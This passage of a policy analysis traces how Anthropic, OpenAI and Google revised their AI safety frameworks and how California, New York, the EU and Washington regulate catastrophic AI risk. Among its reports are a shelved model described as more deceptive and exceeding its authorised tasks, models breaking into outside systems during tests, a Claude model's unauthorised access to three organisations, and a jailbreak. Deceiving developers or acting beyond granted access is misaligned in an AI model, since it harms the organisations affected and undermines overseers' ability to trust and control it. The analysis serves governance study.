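| 2.0 | Tests must leave a sixfold margin of effective compute | Informal estimates of future abilities | Nobody can yet predict the right margin | Looser |
| 2.0 | Tests specified in advance | An argument that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss dangers or be too cautious | Mixed |
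| 2.0 | A model able to copy itself and survive unaided needs stricter safeguards | It needs more testing | The danger at that level does not justify ASL-3 | Looser |
| 2.0 | No threshold for AI research | One added | Fast progress could outpace safety work | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | One threshold for AI research | Two | To show which safeguards each needs | Clarified |
| 2.1 | No threshold for help to state weapons programmes | One added | To show what needs more than ASL-3 | Tighter |
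| 2.1 | Define tests for the next level before reaching it | Review all thresholds when safeguards change | Abilities do not come in neat levels | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security leaves out only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It leaves out all sophisticated or state-controlled insiders | Insiders add little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses | Looser |

A review of the policy's first year led to the first two changes. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days past the three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The breach was trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. But a company bound by someone else's deadline would have had to ask for more time, and a regulator might have given it two weeks or asked for evidence that six months would produce better tests.

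The sixfold margin was meant to cover the growth between tests, which were due whenever effective compute had quadrupled. For example, if a model with an effective compute of 100 passed with the full margin, its successors should stay below the threshold up to 600, and the next test would come at 400. Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests for one kind of danger to show whether a model had this margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It is reasonable to drop a number that nobody can measure, but outsiders cannot tell from the informal estimates that replaced it how much margin is enough.

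The review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, an omission that can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

Anthropic's reason for the change on insiders is plausible. ASL-3 mainly addresses the danger that many people will get unrestricted help with weapons. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards for everyone than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. However, Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3 and had to meet that standard. The current policy recommends that the whole industry guard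 against malicious insiders, including a company's own chief executive, once AI can automate research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed that recommendation in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies don't.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans include maintaining its ASL-3 protections, but protection against theft by powerful states is now only a recommendation.

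Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and American politics had shifted towards prioritising competitiveness. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

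Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined. It considered filling them in with safeguards that were easy to achieve, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The German banks had a similar incentive to report low risks.

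| Version | Earlier rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | No general promise to pause | One company cannot control the overall risk | Looser |
| 3.0 | Two thresholds for AI research | Only the higher one | Fixed levels had proved ambiguous | Looser |
| 3.0 | Covers nuclear and radiological weapons, with cyberattacks under assessment | Covers none of these | None in the policy | Looser |
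| 3.0 | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months | To be more open about risk | Tighter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold could mean faster progress or more productive researchers | It means faster progress | Readers had found it unclear | Clarified |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic chooses its outside reviewers | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves them and can request a review | None listed | Tighter |
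| 3.3, May 2026 | Help for expert-backed teams with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replacing rare experts, for weapons at least comparable to COVID-19 | A closer match to the danger | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unclear whether AI-driven progress counts if the overall pace is flat | It does not count | The concern is runaway acceleration | Clarified |
| 3.4 | All regular staff see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 staff do | Some details are too sensitive | Looser |
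| 3.4 | No duty to disclose redactions | Anthropic must disclose each one | It already did this | Tighter |

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, making it harder to cross in one way and easier in another. A model must now be able to replace specialists of whom there may be only a few hundred in the world, but the weapon no longer has to be far worse than the COVID-19 pandemic. Whether a particular model is now more or less likely to cross the threshold depends on which of the two conditions was harder to meet.

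Anthropic's policy never had a formal threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have removed the policy's references to cyberattacks because it no longer thought they were likely to cause catastrophic harm. Less than six months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's most severe level for cyberattack risk. Two developers can therefore release models with similar hacking skills when only one of them has a threshold to compare the models against.

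Critics of the rewrite mostly objected to the loss of the promise to pause. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have attracted far more attention than admitting in a report that the risk is high. A real pause would also have shown governments that a company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and might now weaken their own without adopting the new reports.

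Williams and Freund initially viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more positively. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic promises to grade itself, though it does not promise to achieve them. Their argument supports admitting that a promise is unrealistic, but it does not show that Anthropic had to make so few firm promises in its place. They make this point themselves and suggest easy additions, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

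Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of the risk reports, because the August 2026 report disclosed a lot that Anthropic could have withheld.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research in five of the eight revisions. From March 2025, a model crossed the lower of the two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

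On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and the duty to write the case. The remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

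Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice as much progress or researchers who are twice as productive. Anthropic answered in April that it meant progress. The difference is large, as a rough calculation by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows:

1. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
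2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of researchers' labour.
3. Researchers therefore have to work between 2² and 3², or four to nine times, as fast.

A threshold based on doubled productivity would probably have been crossed much sooner. Anthropic presented the April change as clarifying what it had always meant, and its original wording about two years of progress supports this.

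The July revision added a comparison with the past. To meet the threshold, AI progress must now be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold. If AI tools doubled the pace but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it back to ninefold, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wants to detect AI progress that speeds up further progress, which it says has been hard to define.

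A month later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth and a factor of two would mean 81-fold, a difference far too small to measure reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

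Cotra, a colleague of the METR researchers, had not seen the private evidence but concluded in November that the threshold had already been crossed. She judged that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the pace had lasted. Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

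On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, since it covers progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had said this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, and that waiting for observed results could mean deciding too late. But Anthropic has not made the forecasts behind the determination public, and he found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom.

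Anthropic does not have to pause when a model meets the threshold. It plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. If a risk report on such a model omits important information, an outside reviewer must see the full text and publish an assessment. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows why this could matter, as it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim in the February edition that the risk was very low.

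### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's policy has always allowed for what its rivals might do. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The third version instead starts with weaker commitments, which Anthropic strengthens under certain conditions.

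It promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that meet the AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control before it continues.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their safety.

Neither promise applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the policy is weakest where Anthropic expects the most pressure. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by comparing its own risk with its competitors', its board and the Trust must approve the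 report.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

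Each clause makes sense for a company that fears that keeping its limits would lose it business to a careless rival without making anyone safer. Together, the clauses let the least careful developer loosen the limits of all the others. OpenAI's conditions, especially the duty to announce an adjustment, reduce this danger, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

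OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version removed the low and medium levels, neither of which had blocked a release. OpenAI now requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at the high level, so the test for release is a judgement about safeguards rather than a rating.

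The same revision removed persuasion from the framework, and OpenAI now deals with it through its terms of use and its rules for how models should behave. A model extremely good at manipulating people would no longer trigger a safeguard under the framework. Five months later, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies were assessing similar technology, so probably either one of them is wrong about whether the danger needs a threshold, or they disagree about how much manipulation counts as severe harm.

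Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. The February 2025 version recommended security levels for different thresholds and began to address models that deceive their developers. The September 2025 version added manipulation to the risks it covers and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses. These changes mostly widened the framework, but Google kept the power to move its alert thresholds after a model reaches them.

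OpenAI changed its rules again in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal requirements and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework while deciding what to do with Astra.

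### When a self-set limit cost something

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says that it developed better classifiers because of the policy, and that some other developers have since introduced similar ones.

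The company also calls the cost reasonable. The episode is good evidence that a self-set threshold can speed up a safeguard the company can afford, but weaker evidence about whether the company would keep a threshold that required something very expensive. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before it had to make that choice.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the safeguards also had a gap, because contractors who helped train the models used them without the biological classifiers. Anthropic had not considered this risk in its February 2026 report. It later disclosed the gap and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

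In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said in its statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

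This is stronger evidence than ASL-3, because OpenAI cancelled a launch instead of adding a safeguard. But customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. A dangerous ability that customers want, such as exceptional skill at finding software flaws, would be a harder test. OpenAI's decision on the first Astra came closer to that test. The company paused some work, added safeguards and then released the model.

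### Learning or erosion

The record fits two explanations. Anthropic may have replaced rules that turned out not to work, as anyone writing the first policy of its kind would. Or it may have kept its rules while they were easy to follow and loosened them when they began to restrict it.

Of the 19 changes in the two tables, nine loosened the policy and five tightened it. The count gives a small change the same weight as the loss of the pause, so the content of the changes matters more. All three of the tighter changes in 2026 concern what Anthropic reports and who reviews it. Three of the four looser ones that year concern which dangers the policy covers or when the company must stop. Anthropic therefore now gives outsiders more information but makes fewer promises they could hold it to.

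Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it, and removed the lower threshold for AI research two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out that its model had reached that threshold. The timing makes it look as if Anthropic was weakening its standards, but a company learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it, so changes would tend to cluster around those moments even if every one were an improvement.

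Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the AI research threshold is the best evidence for learning. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have cited the 1.97 figure, the doubts of METR's researchers or its own safety report from the day before. The announcement also fits Anthropic's argument that the old policy had discouraged such admissions by making them too burdensome. But that argument also implies that Anthropic became more willing to declare a danger once doing so required less of it.

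The roadmap provides some further support. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated system at least as good as its paid outside testers at finding ways around its biological classifiers. It was only moderately confident of succeeding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

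Developers could provide better evidence by continuing to check their models against the old rules after changing them. Anthropic could publish whether its current models would cross the 2025 threshold for an entry-level researcher and, if so, whether it has done everything the old policy would have required. If it has, removing the threshold did little to reduce safety. A developer could also apply each looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to train. It could then still correct a bad rule, but could not loosen one so that a finished model would pass.

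When Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024, it said that the science was not ready and that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Another test of whether developers are learning is therefore whether they restore such numbers as their methods improve, even though a restored margin would restrict them.

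## What AI law fixes and what it leaves to the developer

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, California already required large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks. But the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

A law on catastrophic risks from AI can set thresholds for which developers it covers, how much harm counts as catastrophic, and how much risk of that harm is acceptable. California and the European Union both set the first threshold, but only California sets the second, and neither sets the third. One developer could therefore accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, and another a 1 in 100,000 chance, without either exceeding a numerical limit in either law.

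| Regime | Who is covered | What harm counts | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Text aligned with California's | The developer, subject to any rules from the state's financial regulator |
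| European Union, AI Act | Providers of the most advanced models, presumed to include any above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks, with no casualty figure | The developer, but the AI Office can challenge its decision |
| US federal government | Models that meet unpublished criteria | Mainly cybersecurity risks | The government, case by case |

### Computing power as a test of coverage

The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and training requires expensive hardware that is hard to hide. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* acknowledges these advantages but calls computing power "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can keep a model just below the threshold, and better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation.

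California's law makes the first of these harder by also counting later training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. But a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations stays well below the threshold even if a short further round of training, using 10²⁴, teaches it a dangerous skill.

The EU's lower threshold may have the opposite problem of covering too many models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code. They wrote the code assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the strictest duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the European Commission to raise the threshold, consider models' capabilities as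 well, or give companies a quick way to show that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced.

California sets thresholds for both computing power and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only these companies need a framework. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could train an equally dangerous model without one. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

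The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and each year after, whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can check which companies are covered. Any update would require the legislature to amend the law.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm of the size in the table. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

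- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Nor does harm from information already publicly available in much the same form.

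Some large harms fall outside the definition. If a gang directs a model through every step of an attack that does $2 billion in damage, the attack arguably does not qualify, because humans supervised the model throughout. A hundred separate attacks that each cost $100 million would do $10 billion in damage, but none would reach the single-incident threshold. A developer's framework can cover such cases, but the law does not require it to.

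The figures still make frameworks easier to compare. OpenAI used California's figures in the framework it wrote for legal purposes, but kept a much higher threshold for severe harm in its older Preparedness Framework. Setting a number in law seems to have changed what at least one company wrote.

### California's duty to follow one's own framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include protecting model weights, using outside evaluators, managing risks from models it uses internally, and defining and assessing its capability thresholds. The law does not specify how dangerous a model may be before it reaches a threshold, or which safeguards must follow.

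By default, the law requires the developer to send the state a summary of its risk assessments on internal use every three months, but the developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it reports that schedule in writing.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its compliance, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. The law sets no separate penalty for a weak threshold. The first US power-grid standards had a similar gap for incomplete lists of critical assets.

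A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a $500 million company and 0.005% for a $20 billion one. A company might fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the penalty, especially if its staff had to explain in court why they ignored a safety rule they had written.

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The original version applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendments, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, replaced this test with California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework (Davis Polk, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026) reports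 the same maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

The main difference between the New York and California laws is who can add to them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended New York act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. California's law gives no agency a comparable power over frameworks. The department might use its power to require more precise thresholds, and it has experience with companies that estimate their own risk because it already supervises banks. It is less clear whether the department could set an acceptable level of risk. The act had not yet taken effect in early December 2026.

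### The EU lets developers write the criteria but asks for reasons

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a company that signs the safety chapter must put in its framework:

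1. Its risk acceptance criteria, including risk tiers, with a justification for them.
2. The safeguards it would need at each tier.
3. An estimate of when it expects to have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far.
4. Whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decisions to proceed, and how.

The company then compares each model with its criteria. If the risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces a further commitment to base decisions about developing, releasing or using the model on the result.

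METR (2025) published a free template for such a framework, with example wording and placeholders for the company to fill in. This is close to NIST's design, except that the Code also calls for a reason for each criterion.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as "a minimum standard for appropriate risk management" that goes far beyond current industry practice. This is true of the process, since every signatory has to identify risks, test models and report to the regulator, but the Code does not set a minimum for how safe a model must be. It requires each framework to be "state-of-the-art", which could stop a company from falling far behind its competitors, but matching the best of them is not enough if they all accept too much risk.

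Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. They must log every change with a reason and review the framework at least once a year after releasing a model. The review must list any times they failed to follow the framework. The public may see only a summary, and only where the Code requires one.

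### What the AI Office can do about a weak criterion

Suppose a company decides that a 1% yearly chance of a disaster killing 1,000 people is acceptable. The AI Office could respond in several steps:

1. It could raise the matter in a technical compliance dialogue, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls its "first tool of choice".
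2. It could formally request the evidence behind the 1%.
3. It could obtain access to the model and test it.
4. It could require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It could impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The company could not defend itself just by showing that it had met its own criterion, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. That gives the AI Office more power over a weak criterion than California's attorney general has. But the company could reply that neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit below 1%. The AI Office would then have to argue from the evidence that the risk was unacceptable,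 possibly in court.

The AI Office would also need enough experts to make that argument. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter warning that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter's signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

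### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

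The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, including the Hugging Face break-in and a Claude model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk describes further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

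*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to accidents during tests. The Code expects signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but signing is voluntary. If the exemption covers internal testing, the AI Office will find it harder to challenge a threshold that a company uses only during development.

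None of the reported steps has directly challenged a company's risk tiers or acceptance criteria. The requests about changes to risk assessments come closest. The AI Office may have brought up the criteria in its private dialogues.

### Washington's unpublished criteria

The US federal government has taken nearly the opposite approach. It decides which models are too risky, but has not published a threshold.

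In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and criticises the administration for classifying the details. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing and invokes no law that would permit it.

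The government soon showed it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.

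Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon had apparently told the government about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The article calls the government's decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold. It adds that the government's poor relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

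Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

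This approach does prevent a developer from choosing a lenient threshold for itself. The government can also respond to new evidence, such as a jailbreak, without waiting for a rule change. And a company that does not know the exact threshold cannot design a model to stay just below it, as power plant owners did with the 1,500-megawatt criterion.

But a developer cannot build safeguards to meet a standard it has not seen. If the government shares the criteria only with the companies, they can plan, but the public still cannot check whether the government treats similar models alike. California's law at least lets outsiders read a developer's framework and argue that it is too weak. If the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government was too strict with Anthropic in June or too lenient with another company. Secrecy also makes it harder for states to follow federal definitions.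 California's Department of Technology is supposed to align its definitions with federal ones where it can, which it cannot do if it can't see them.

### Does liability reward vague promises?

A company that is liable for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise little. A developer that promises to test its models every month breaks California law if it waits six weeks between tests, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" can wait six months. Coglianese and Lazer's model of management-based regulation predicts the same incentive.

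An example with invented numbers shows when the problem arises. Suppose a precise promise is worth $3 million a year to a developer because it attracts customers and staff. Without special effort, the developer would break the promise twice a year and pay the fine each time, but it can spend money to make sure it keeps the promise. The table shows its most profitable choice.

| Yearly cost of keeping the promise | Fine of $1 million per breach | Fine of $10 million per breach |
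|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Makes the promise and keeps it | Makes the promise and keeps it |
| $2.5 million | Makes the promise and breaks it | Makes the promise and keeps it |
| $5 million | Makes the promise and breaks it | Does not make the promise |

The higher fine improves compliance in the second row but leads the developer in the third to drop its promise. Stricter penalties can therefore make frameworks both more reliable and less ambitious. If the law required the promise, the developer in the third row would keep it under the higher fine, because that would cost $5 million instead of $20 million.

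The example leaves out several pressures against weak promises, including publication. California requires a company to publish a reason for every material change, so the company cannot quietly delete an inconvenient rule. Critics can respond, as they did when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. But the state does not have to approve the reason, and the company can redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

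Published frameworks can also be compared. The SaferAI researchers who scored twelve companies in 2025 could show which had left out practices others had adopted. A company with a noticeably weak framework may lose customers or attract stricter regulation. Comparison works less well for phrases such as "reasonably hardened", since two companies can use the same words and mean different things. It also does little if all the frameworks in the industry are vague.

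Whistleblowers can reveal how a company interprets a phrase in practice. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the law, or if they report information that gives them reasonable cause to believe the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters more here, because a company with a very weak framework may never violate that framework. An engineer could report that a model is dangerous even though it passed every test the company had promised to run. These particular protections do not cover all staff, and an employee may not want to risk a career over a disagreement about an ambiguous threshold.

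The regulator's power to ask for reasons is probably the strongest of these checks, because it applies to the criterion itself. In the EU, a company that writes "we test as appropriate" can expect the AI Office to ask what it considers appropriate, and the Office can test the answer against the model. California's attorney general has no equivalent power, and can sue a company for breaking its commitments but cannot require it to make better ones.

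### Evidence from the 2026 frameworks

The frameworks companies have published since California's law took effect in January 2026 give the argument some support. Anthropic weakened its promises on pausing and security when it rewrote its framework in February, and Google can still change an alert threshold after a model has reached it.

But Anthropic also added precise promises that outsiders or staff could easily catch it breaking, such as its deadlines for risk reports and its duty to disclose redactions. A company whose main aim was to avoid liability would not have added these. The simple form of the argument fits the table less well than a narrower version, in which Anthropic became more precise about duties that burden it little and less firm about the one that could halt its business.

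Liability is probably not the main cause, though. Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite, and it had been loosening parts of its policy since 2024, before California passed its law. Vague wording, such as xAI's "may utilize", also appeared before the law took effect.

OpenAI's two documents also raise the possibility of a company putting modest commitments in the framework it writes for regulators and keeping more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. OpenAI is not a clear example, because its legal framework uses the lower threshold for severe harm. But a court deciding whether OpenAI had broken "its own frontier AI framework" might first have to determine which promises that phrase covers.

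Scoring the 2026 frameworks on the same 65 criteria that SaferAI used in 2025 would be a better test. If liability makes companies vaguer, the frameworks of developers that California's law covers should have become less precise relative to those of other developers, particularly on promises that are expensive to keep. New York will provide another comparison if its regulator uses its rulemaking power to require specific thresholds.

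## Proposals for common minimum thresholds and who would set them

California's law defines a catastrophe but lets each developer decide what probability of one is acceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risks, although governments made this a goal at the Seoul summit in 2024. Researchers have proposed ways to derive common thresholds and asked experts who should set them.

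### Limits on risk and limits on ability

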